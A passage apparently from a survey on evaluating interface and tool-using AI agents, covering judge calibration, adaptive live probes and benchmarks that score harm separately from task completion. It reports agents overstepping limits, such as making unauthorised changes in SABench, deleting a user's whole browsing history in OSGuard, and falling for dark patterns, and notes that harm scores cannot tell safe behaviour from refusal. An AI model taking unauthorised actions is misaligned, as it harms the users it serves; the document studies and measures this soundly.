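The researchers created a known gap in the log by using low-dose patients as the log and high-dose patients as the target. Labels reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When the researchers divided the patients by gender instead, the two groups had received similar doses and the error was already close to zero, so labels helped little. The benefit levelled off after about 700 labels for potassium and 500 for sodium, by which point the log and labels together covered the possible doses almost evenly.

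Mandyam and colleagues checked the models' predictions against real blood tests, but only for doses that doctors had actually given. The method needs predictions for the other doses, and those could be less accurate. Each decision also had only one step, and its result was a single number. Most interface tasks are harder to label, but an evaluator could still ask a model to predict a measurable result. The model could predict what would be in the basket and which deliveries would be scheduled after a tap, and a program could compare this with the user's request. If the model were asked only whether the tap is correct, it could more easily miss the monthly deliveries.

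### Correcting a cheap judge with a few trusted labels

If the agent can produce complete answers or runs, the evaluator can have a cheap model judge all of them and pay for trusted labels on a small sample. Suppose the judge passes 80% of an agent's 1,000 runs. People check 100 of the 1,000 and pass 70, while the judge passed 80 of the same 100. The evaluator subtracts this 10-point difference from the judge's overall 80% and reports a success rate of 70%.

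This correction may not work for another agent. If the second agent often starts subscriptions and the judge rarely notices, the judge might overestimate that agent's success rate by 30 points, and the first agent's correction would remove only 10. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, recommend checking the correction separately for each new system, with about 50 to 200 trusted labels. If the corrected scores are still wrong on average, the evaluator should recalibrate the judge or not report a success rate for that system. Even with 100 labels, the evaluator may miss a small error, because the standard error is about 4 points if people and the judge disagree on a fifth of the runs.

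Landesberg and Narayan tested the approach on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They fitted a curve from the judge's scores to the trusted scores, with answer length as an extra input because judges tend to favour long answers. The calibrated judge ordered 94.4% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 90.9% for the raw scores. Calibration made more difference to the reported uncertainty, because intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time never did with raw scores but did about 95% of the time after the correction. The check showed that the calibrated scores for a system designed to be unhelpful were still 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

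GPT-5 provided the trusted scores in this test, and the much cheaper GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. The results therefore show that a cheap model can replace an expensive one for judging single text answers. They are weaker evidence that it can replace people, and they don't cover interface tasks.

The same study tested inverse propensity scoring on logged answers and found that a high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. For three systems that differed from the logged one, smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from less than 1% of the log to more than 80%. But the estimates still ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Evenly spread weights can't make up for missing records. If nobody in a log tapped "Buy again", the log has no information about that button, even though equal weights give a perfect effective sample size.

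Landesberg and Narayan measure coverage by the share of logged answers that would be typical of the new system. They recommend at least 70% before relying on a log, but coverage for the three systems was between 19% and 49%. By their formula, low coverage roughly doubles the standard error at most, but they report total increases of 24 to 61 times, so most of the increase must come from differences between the systems even among the typical answers. Their probabilities were also unreliable, since an exact copy of the logged system had an effective sample size of 26% before smoothing, when it should have been close to 100%.

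Evaluators often have trusted labels for an old system but not for its replacement. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives more weight to the old answers that most resemble the new ones, using numerical representations of the text instead of probabilities. In estimates of how often people preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to other models', this method reduced the average error from 7.5 points with the plain correction to 1.0 point. For GPT-4, the error fell from 8.6 to 4.9 points. The method assumes that the judge makes similar errors on similar answers. This is risky for interface agents, because taps on "Add to basket" and "Subscribe" may look alike even though the judge scores only one of them wrongly. Xiang and colleagues leave multi-step tasks to future work.

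### Choosing which live runs to pay for

Evaluators can't easily learn from labels how an agent will handle screens that nobody recorded. They can learn this from live runs, but each run takes time and preparation, so it makes sense to use them where the log has the least information. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) proposes a method for this, called CAD, which combines a fixed log with a limited number of live runs, or *probes*.

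CAD chooses the probes by comparing two sets of visits. Let d(s, a) be the share of the target policy's visits in which it is in state s and takes action a. Let q(s, a) be the same share in the log and probes combined. The mismatch is

Ψ = Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a)

where the sum covers all pairs of states and actions. Ψ has its minimum value of 1 when the data match the target policy's visits exactly, and it grows without limit if the data leave out something the target policy does. Under certain conditions, the mean squared error of the final estimate is at most a constant times Ψ/n, where n is the total number of runs.

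Suppose a log has 100 runs of the printer-paper task. People searched for the paper in 95 of them and opened the order history in 5. A new agent opens the order history 60% of the time, and the evaluator can do at most 20 live runs. The comparison of options below counts only this choice.

| Live runs | Searches in the data | Order history in the data | Ψ | Ψ/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5 | 7.37 | 0.074 |
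| 20 by the new agent | 103 | 17 | 2.73 | 0.023 |
| 20 that all open the order history | 95 | 25 | 1.93 | 0.016 |

The log already has plenty of searches, so the last option is the best use of the budget. The new agent would need 33 runs of its own to reach the same value of Ψ/n.

In a real app, a run may have to pass through several screens before it reaches the one that matters. CAD therefore considers only patterns of visits that some policy could produce from the usual starting point. It divides the budget into rounds (three in the experiments) and does the following in each:

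1. It estimates from all the data so far how the software responds to each action. If nobody has tried an action in some state, it treats every next state as equally likely.
2. It combines this estimate with the target policy's action probabilities to predict which states the target policy will visit.
3. It finds the achievable pattern of probe visits that reduces the mismatch most, given the existing data.
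4. It turns this pattern into a *probe policy*, runs that policy in the software and adds the results to the data.

After the last round, the method weights each observed reward by the fraction of the target policy's visits that go to that state and action, divided by the same fraction in the combined data. Unlike ordinary sequential weights, these aren't multiplied together over the steps of a run.

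Li and colleagues tested CAD in three settings. Gridworld is a small maze with 15 positions and four moves. LunarLander is a simple simulation of landing a spacecraft, with its continuous states sorted into 160 groups. The third test used recordings of human drivers from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset as the log and ran the probes in a driving simulator, with 40 groups of states and 25 groups of actions. The table gives the root mean squared error in each task's reward units. The last three columns combine the log with different kinds of probe.

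| Task | Logged runs | Probes | Log only | Random probes | Target policy as probe | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Gridworld | 100 | 200 | 2.97 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 10 | 10.99 | 11.74 | 10.61 | 7.96 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 200 | 10.99 | 13.59 | 7.45 | 4.87 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0.0382 | 0.0314 | 0.0234 | 0.0113 |
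| Driving | 1,000 | 200 | 0.0386 | 0.0251 | 0.0144 | 0.0139 |
| Driving | 500 | 100 | 0.0403 | 0.0288 | 0.0155 | 0.0172 |

In Gridworld and driving, CAD helped most when there were few probes. Five well-chosen runs corrected most of the error in Gridworld, where the true value was 3.016. With 200 probes, running the target policy worked almost as well in both tasks, and it did slightly better in the last row, although that difference could be due to chance. CAD kept a clear lead in LunarLander, but its typical error of 4.87 was large for a true value of about 14. The researchers also scaled the LunarLander data using 20,000 episodes of the target policy, which a real evaluator wouldn't have.

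The results don't include the simplest alternative, which is to ignore the log and average the target policy's outcomes over its own live runs. For an agent that completes about half its tasks, 100 runs give a standard error of 5 percentage points without any assumptions about states or weights. An evaluator would need to know that CAD does better than this before adopting it.

### What CAD would need in an app

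CAD assumes that the app responds the same way during the probes as it did when people made the recordings, and that the probes and recordings start from the same range of conditions. The evaluator would therefore have to use a test account, restore its basket and order history before each run, and probably keep the same version of the app.

The evaluator also has to know how likely the target agent is to take each action in each state. Most closed models don't provide these probabilities, but an evaluator can estimate them by showing the agent the same screen 20 times and counting how often it chooses each action. This is easy for recorded screens, but CAD also needs the probabilities in states that the log doesn't contain, and the evaluator has no screenshots of those until a probe reaches them.

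Grouping the states is probably the hardest part. CAD works with a short list of states, so the evaluator faces the same problem as when merging screens in a task graph. If two product pages with different delivery addresses share a group, the estimate can stay wrong however many probes the evaluator adds. Li and colleagues' analysis for grouped states includes such an error, which shrinks only if the average reward within a group is similar for all the policies involved. If the evaluator treats every history as a separate state, each state has about one visit, and CAD has too little data to predict where the agent will go.

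A simpler method would use targeted runs without a full map of the app. The evaluator tests the agent on the recorded screens to find where it often leaves the recorded path. At each of those screens, they restore the app to that state, let the agent take its own action and continue live, and use the share of successful runs as the missing label. In the earlier example, the label for the order history screen is 0.5. With 40 live runs from that screen, uncertainty about the label adds a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points to the estimated success rate of 66%. Running the whole task 40 times would give a standard error of about 7.5 points. The targeted runs are also shorter, but the estimate still relies on the labels for the rest of the task.

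### Judging live runs when the app is closed

Each live run also has to be judged. AndroidWorld's checkers can inspect the data stored by its apps, but most commercial apps don't allow this. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 350 live tasks in 94 such apps, along with a judge called GRADE that uses screenshots and any screen-reader data the phone provides.

People write guidelines for each task under three headings. *Operational obligations* are the things the agent must do, whichever route it takes. *Output quality* covers anything the agent has to write or create. *Negative constraints* are things it must not do, such as making a payment when the user only asked for a preview. A vision-language model goes through the run step by step and notes relevant evidence, including details that appear on only one screen, such as a price. It then checks this evidence against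 the guidelines and decides whether the run passes.

This lets the agent take any route, but the judge can still fail a run that does something harmful before ending on an acceptable screen. If the guidelines for the printer-paper task forbid new subscriptions and the screenshots show one, the run fails. The judge would still miss a subscription that never appears on the screen.

Sui and colleagues compared GRADE with carefully reviewed human verdicts on 879 runs:

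| | People passed the run | People failed the run |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE passed the run | 188 | 86 |
| GRADE failed the run | 25 | 580 |

GRADE and the human reviewers agreed on 87.37% of the runs. But most runs were failures, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with the reviewers on 76%. Almost a third of the runs that GRADE passed were failures, and its verdicts gave an overall success rate of 31%, compared with 24% from the human verdicts. On 100 visually ambiguous runs, GRADE agreed with the expert verdict 73% of the time. Five non-experts with the same guidelines agreed with the expert verdict between 56% and 67% of the time, so these runs were hard for people too.

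The judge's accuracy depends heavily on the model used. Gemini 3 Pro, used for the results above, wrongly passed 86 runs. GPT-4o wrongly passed 279, usually because it missed a small visual detail such as the wrong item being selected.

These errors are a particular problem for an evaluator who can do only a few live runs. At GRADE's average error rate, 20 probes would produce two or three wrong verdicts. CAD gives some runs much more weight than others, so a single wrong verdict could noticeably change the estimate. For an audit this small, it is probably better to have people check the runs. The full set of 350 tasks takes much more work, since each run can take up to 40 minutes on a real phone, with someone watching for interruptions. Sui and colleagues ran each task only once per agent.

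For larger tests, the evaluator could correct GRADE's scores with a sample of human verdicts, but one correction is unlikely to work for every agent. GRADE passed 13% of the failures across the 879 runs, so at that rate an agent that failed every task would still score about 13%. One tested agent, MAI-UI-8B, scored only 9.7%, so GRADE probably passes a smaller share of that agent's failures than of other agents' failures, perhaps because a weak agent's failures are easier to spot. A proper correction would require human verdicts on a sample of each agent's runs.

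## Actions that look equivalent but are not equally safe

More labels and live runs help an evaluator credit valid actions that the recording lacks. They don't show that "Subscribe" is harmful unless someone also checks what the action does besides putting paper in the basket. A benchmark can miss a harmful action for four reasons, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

### Four ways to miss a subscription

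| Fault | Printer-paper example | Agent that starts monthly deliveries | More careful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose matching | "Subscribe" lies within 14% of the screen from "Add to basket" | Right | Right |
| Harmful member of an equivalence class | The class holds every button that puts one box in the basket | Right | Right |
| One zero for all deviations | The strict rule rejects "Subscribe" and a harmless scroll | Wrong | Wrong |
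| Careless reference path | The annotator left a "Deliver monthly" box ticked | Right | Wrong for unticking it |

A stricter rule for matching taps fixes the loose match but not the equivalence class, because "Subscribe" belongs to that class however precisely the agent taps it. Even if "Subscribe" is removed from the class, tapping it gets the same score of zero as a harmless scroll.

A careless reference path is the worst case, because the benchmark then ranks a careless agent above a careful one. Suppose the "Deliver monthly" box is already ticked when the product page opens, and the annotator taps "Add to basket" without noticing. An agent that does the same matches all five steps. An agent that unticks the box first gets a mismatch, and the script moves on before the agent can add the paper to the basket, so the agent scores 80% and fails the episode. Accepting the untick as an alternative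 would restore the careful agent's mark, but the careless agent would still get full marks.

People often leave unwanted options selected. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added *dark patterns*, designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend, to 55 live websites. When an unwanted option was already selected, the 29 human participants avoided it only 44.1% of the time, and five agents avoided it between 13.3% and 36.7% of the time. The human figure comes from a small sample, about 15 of 34 encounters. Annotators who know that others will reuse their recordings may be more careful than these participants.

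In a larger test, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, found that people fell for 54.5% of "sneaking" patterns, which include extras added to an order by default. Defaults can also harm privacy, as in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), where a subscription form has a ticked box that allows the company to use personal information for advertising. Even if an annotator unticks such a box, a reviewer who removes superfluous steps, as Deng and colleagues did for Mind2Web, could delete that step because the task can be finished without it.

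### What the last screen leaves out

A live test that ends with a look at the basket also misses the subscription if the delivery schedule appears only in the account settings. Other kinds of evidence reveal more:

| What the agent did | Last screen | Account data before and after | Record of every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started monthly deliveries | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Started them, then cancelled | Missed | Missed if the account keeps no trace | Detected |
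| Changed the basket without the confirmation the user had asked for | Missed | Missed | Detected |

Account data help only if the checker looks beyond the requested result. Cuvin and colleagues, for example, count a flower order as a success even if it includes an unwanted vase, and they score separately whether the dark pattern worked. On their generated websites, people reached the goal in 81.0% of attempts and fell for the dark pattern in 31.0%. The two rates add up to 112%, so people did both in at least 12% of attempts.

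In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of evidence. They check the records and mailboxes of simulated businesses, then read the agent's actions to see, for instance, whether it asked before paying. They can do this because they built the businesses themselves.

### Permission, success and harm as separate records

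*Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) applies off-policy evaluation to choices that can cause harm. The study uses eleven simulated office tools for reading documents, closing support tickets and giving customers discounts. One ticket tool checks current approvals before closing a ticket, while cheaper and administrative versions can close one without approval. A policy makes one complete choice per task, so the study does not cover screens or sequences of steps.

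Li records three things about each choice:

- *Permission* is whether the user's account may make this call at all. The program removes forbidden calls before the policy chooses, and checks again just before execution.
- *Task success* is whether the result matches the request, according to the returned data or the database.
- An *unsafe outcome* is a permitted call that breaks a business rule, such as closing a ticket without its current approval.

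Permission is an absolute limit, so no predicted benefit can justify a forbidden call. The other two go into a utility formula:

r = s − λ_c · c − λ_l · ℓ/100 − λ_u · u − 0.05e

Here, s is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, c is the cost, ℓ is the delay in milliseconds, u is 1 for an unsafe outcome, and e is the number of records named in the call that fall outside the request. The default weights are 1 for cost, 0 for delay and 2 for an unsafe outcome. Doing nothing scores 0.

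Ignoring costs, "Add to basket" would score 1 and a harmless failure 0. "Subscribe" would score 1 − 2 = −1 if the evaluator counts the paper in the basket as success. The formula therefore gives different scores to actions that a match score treats alike, but averaging can hide the difference. An agent that succeeds in 90% of tasks and causes harm without succeeding in the other 10% has an average utility of 0.7, the same as an agent that succeeds in 70% and does nothing in the rest.

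The same problem appears in Li's results for a setting where some of the information about approvals was out of date:

| Policy | Success | Unsafe outcomes | Cost per success | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the complete or approval-checking tool | 55.93% | 0% | 0.184 | 0.456 |
| Choose by predicted reward | 57.77% | 0.50% | 0.095 | 0.512 |

The policy with no unsafe outcomes has lower utility, mainly because its tools cost more. The other policy caused about 50 unsafe outcomes in 10,000 test tasks, but these lowered its average utility by only 0.01. If both policies kept making the same choices, the penalty per unsafe outcome would have to be about 13 instead of 2 for the safer policy to have higher utility.

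Acting less often didn't guarantee safety. A cautious policy that acted in only 43% of tasks had unsafe outcomes in 0.88% of them, compared with 0.81% for a similar policy that acted in 74%. The cautious policy's decision to act depended partly on whether it had enough earlier examples, and this check didn't reliably identify outdated approvals.

In one set of runs, the logging policy never used the approval-checking tools for tickets and discounts, or the tool for reading documents in batches. Li's evaluator therefore did not report a value for policies that relied on these tools, even though they were permitted to use them. This included the policy that had no unsafe outcomes in the table. Recordings of interface tasks could have the same gap. If annotators always take the quickest route, the log contains no evidence about an agent that checks the delivery terms first.

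Where the log had support, Li compared the estimates with the policies' actual utility. The table gives the average absolute errors in two conditions. "Direct" means a reward model without importance weights.

| Condition | Direct | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward model | 0.0139 | 0.0272 |
| Changed environment | 0.0948 | 0.0227 |

In an earlier version of the linear test, which used a different set of policies, the doubly robust estimator was far more accurate than the direct model. The direct model had subtracted each tool's listed cost instead of learning the actual one. Once it predicted the full result, it did better than the doubly robust estimator. In the changed environment, approvals were more often out of date, services failed more often, and users sometimes lost their permission just before execution. The direct model had learned from the old environment, while the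 doubly robust estimator could correct the model's predictions with logs from the new one. An evaluator with only the old logs could not have made that correction.

These errors are small for comparing overall utility but large for detecting harm. With a penalty of 2, an error of 0.0227 is equivalent to 1.1 percentage points of unsafe outcomes, more than twice the 0.50% rate of the policy in the earlier table.

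### Comparing two agents when neither can be scored

Li also shows that an evaluator can sometimes measure the difference between two policies without knowing the value of either. Suppose a test has two equally common screens and scores each choice separately. On the search screen, the current agent taps the suggestion that adds a photo-paper filter, which finds the right paper 10% of the time. The new agent taps the search button, which finds it 70% of the time. The log contains both actions. On the product page, both agents tap "Buy again", which the log doesn't contain.

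If "Buy again" succeeds with an unknown probability x, the current agent's value is 0.05 + 0.5x and the new agent's is 0.35 + 0.5x. The current agent's value could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, and the new agent's from 35% to 85%. But the difference is always 30 percentage points, because the 0.5x term is the same for both.

This works without further assumptions only if the two policies give the same probability to every action that the log doesn't support. Otherwise, the data allow a range of possible differences with a width of

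W = (highest reward − lowest reward) × average of Σ |π_new(a|x) − π_old(a|x)|

where the sum covers the unsupported actions in situation x. If the current agent tapped "Subscribe" instead, and the log didn't contain that either, the sum would be 2 on half the screens and W would be 1. The new agent could then be anything from 20 points worse to 80 points better.

Li avoids such gaps by letting the new policy replace the current one only where both make the same choice or the log supports both choices. In all five tests on choosing functions from a public dataset, this made the difference between the policies' values identifiable, although neither value was identifiable on its own. But enough data to identify the difference may still be too little to estimate it precisely. Across 15 runs on that dataset, the conservative intervals never showed a definite improvement.

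The cancellation can also hide a harm that the agents share. If both tapped "Subscribe" on the product page, the difference would still be 30 points, and a developer might release the higher-scoring agent even though it starts unwanted deliveries. Cancellation is also harder to use for whole tasks, because an agent that gets the wrong search results may never reach the same product page as the other agent, and their later actions would then no longer cancel.

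### Completion and harm in the same runs

Several benchmarks separately report how often an agent reaches the goal and how often it does so without breaking a rule, instead of using a combined utility. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) has 375 tasks in three business web applications. At every step, the agent sees the rules, such as a requirement to ask before deleting a record. A task counts toward "completion under policy" only if the agent finishes it without breaking any of its rules.

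*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) starts with desktop tasks that its test agent could already complete, then changes the environment so that an easy shortcut would cause harm. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the modified version adds visits to other websites to the browsing history. An agent that deletes the whole history passes the original checker but removes records the user wanted to keep.

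*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, which tests agents that use email, calendar and support-ticket tools instead of screens. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program compares this list with every change the agent made. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's complaint. Four of the eleven models also commented on a linked internal ticket, which a check for the reply alone would miss.

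The table compares the two scores. Olieslagers and colleagues built one of the tested systems, Fo, so their comparison is not an independent one.

| Test | Goal reached | Goal reached without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| ST-WebAgentBench, average of three agents | 24.3% | 15.0% |
| OSGuard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 62.2% |
| SABench, unambiguous tasks, eleven models | 86.1% | 82.6% |
| Olieslagers and colleagues, trap tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 66% |
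| Olieslagers and colleagues, trap tasks, Fo | 88% | 85% |

The researchers deliberately included situations where harm was likely, so the gaps don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. The gaps also depend on what counts as success. SABench reports violations in 12.8% of successful runs across all its tasks, but this includes ambiguous requests, for which the goal automatically counts as reached and any change the agent makes before asking a clarifying question is a violation. Among successful runs on unambiguous tasks, the rate is 4.1%.

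An agent's completion rate is a poor predictor of the harm it does. On SABench, GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 88.1% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), two agents with some of the highest completion rates were also the most susceptible to dark patterns.

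A low harm score isn't enough to show that an agent acts safely. In ST-WebAgentBench, the weakest agent had the smallest gap between overall completion (12.8%) and completion under policy (10.3%), because it rarely got far enough for the rules to matter. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which trains computer-use agents, points out that a score for avoiding harm can't distinguish a safe continuation from a refusal or an ordinary failure. *MobileSafetyBench* (2024) scores both safety and helpfulness in its tests on emulated Android phones.

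Olieslagers and colleagues pair each trap with a control in which one changed detail makes the action correct, so an agent can't do well by always refusing. In a control for the printer-paper task, the user would ask for a monthly delivery, so the agent should tap "Subscribe" there but not in the original task.

A benchmark that measures only completion can also make a safer agent look worse. In another SABench experiment, instructing GPT-5.4 to ask before risky changes reduced its rate of unauthorised changes from 18.3% to 5.2%, but its goal rate fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. Offline scores could fall in a similar way. For example, Qu and colleagues' typical set of actions doesn't let the agent ask the user a question, so a benchmark with that set can't credit it for asking.

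### How little a clean record proves

Ordinary actions make up most of a per-step average, but one unwanted subscription may matter more than ten harmless wrong taps. Estimating the rate of rare harm also takes far more data than estimating an overall success rate.

Suppose an evaluator observes 300 independent steps without an unsafe action. If the true probability of an unsafe action is p per step, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is still 5% when p is about 0.01, so the test can't rule out a rate of 1% per step at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the chance of at least one unsafe action in an eight-step task is

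1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks contain an unsafe action, the evaluator would need about 3,000 independent tasks (24,000 steps) without one.

The calculation also assumes that every step offers the same opportunity for harm. If only 10 of the 300 screens have a "Subscribe" button, a clean record is consistent with the agent tapping it on up to 26% of such screens. Testing on 300 screens that each have a harmful option would give much more evidence than testing on 300 ordinary ones. A benchmark made up of such screens measures harm per risky screen, so the evaluator also needs to know how often users' tasks lead to them.

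Adding new tasks improves an estimate of the harm rate more than repeating the same ones. Olieslagers and colleagues found no clear harm in 172 trap runs with Fo after reviewing the violations their graders had flagged. If the runs were independent, the harm rate could still be as high as 1.7%. But they came from 60 tasks that Fo attempted up to three times each. If Fo always behaved the same way on a given task, the rate could be as high as about 5%.

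Agents tend to repeat their behaviour. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models five attempts at each of 110 simulated workplace tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash was safe on all five attempts for 23.6% of tasks and unsafe on all five for 53.6%, so it behaved consistently on about three-quarters of them. The researchers report the share of tasks with no violation in any attempt, because even one violation can do lasting damage. This share ranged from 9.1% for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 72.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks were deliberately difficult, since the researchers built the initial set from cases where another model had usually acted unsafely.

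### Labelling progress and harm separately

An offline benchmark could record more about harm without running the app, by asking labellers two questions about each action. The first is whether the action moves the task towards the requested result, and the second is whether it also does something harmful that the user didn't authorise. Suppose the strip of past orders also has a "Cancel order" button for a delivery that is still on its way:

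| Action | Progress | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| "Add to basket" | Yes | No |
| "Buy again" | Yes | No |
| Scroll past the item | No | No |
| "Subscribe" | Yes | Yes |
| "Cancel order" | No | Yes |

The evaluator can report both the share of steps at which the agent makes progress without causing harm and the number of harmful actions it takes. These measures distinguish an agent that scrolls too far from one that signs up for an unwanted subscription. If the reference path is careless, labellers would also have to judge whether each recorded action makes progress and whether it causes harm.

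OSGuard shows that labeling actions for safety is practical. Its annotators classified 324 actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, using only the instruction and the current screen. These labels separate harmless deviations from harmful ones, but an unsafe action gets the same label whether or not it advances the task, so they don't separate "Subscribe" from "Cancel order".

The main objection is that harm depends on context. "Subscribe" is the right action if the user asked for paper every month, so a label has to apply to an action together with an instruction and a state, rather than to a button alone. The text an agent enters can matter too. In one BARC-Bench task, a manager asks for a meeting with an employee about a performance problem. The agent may create the calendar event, but it would expose the problem to the whole company if it put the reason in the title.

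Harm can also depend on later steps. If the "Deliver monthly" box is ticked, clicking "Add to basket" does no lasting damage as long as the agent unticks the box at checkout. Annotators would have to label the choice on the product page as harmful unless the agent changes it before ordering. Evaluators can't check this condition with one-path scoring, but they can with a targeted live run using a test account.

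Some cases will remain disputed. Three people reviewed 106 possible changes from SABench and judged whether the user had authorised each one. For 28 changes, there was no majority for either yes or no. The majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the other 78. A benchmark can keep disputed actions in a separate category instead of forcing a yes or no.

The definition of harm affects the measured rate of harm more than the ranking of agents. When SABench counted only unauthorised changes that people outside the organisation could see, the rate fell from 15.2% to 7.6%, but the order of the models stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Developers can therefore use such labels to compare agents even if the exact rate is debatable.

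Automatic labelling is less reliable where the context matters most. The best model judge in OSGuard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, correctly classified every action from ordinary task runs, but only 50% of the 58 actions from tasks with added hazards. Calling every one of those 58 actions "allowed" would have scored 53%. Newer models may do better, but a benchmark that used this judge to label "Subscribe" would probably need people to check the result.
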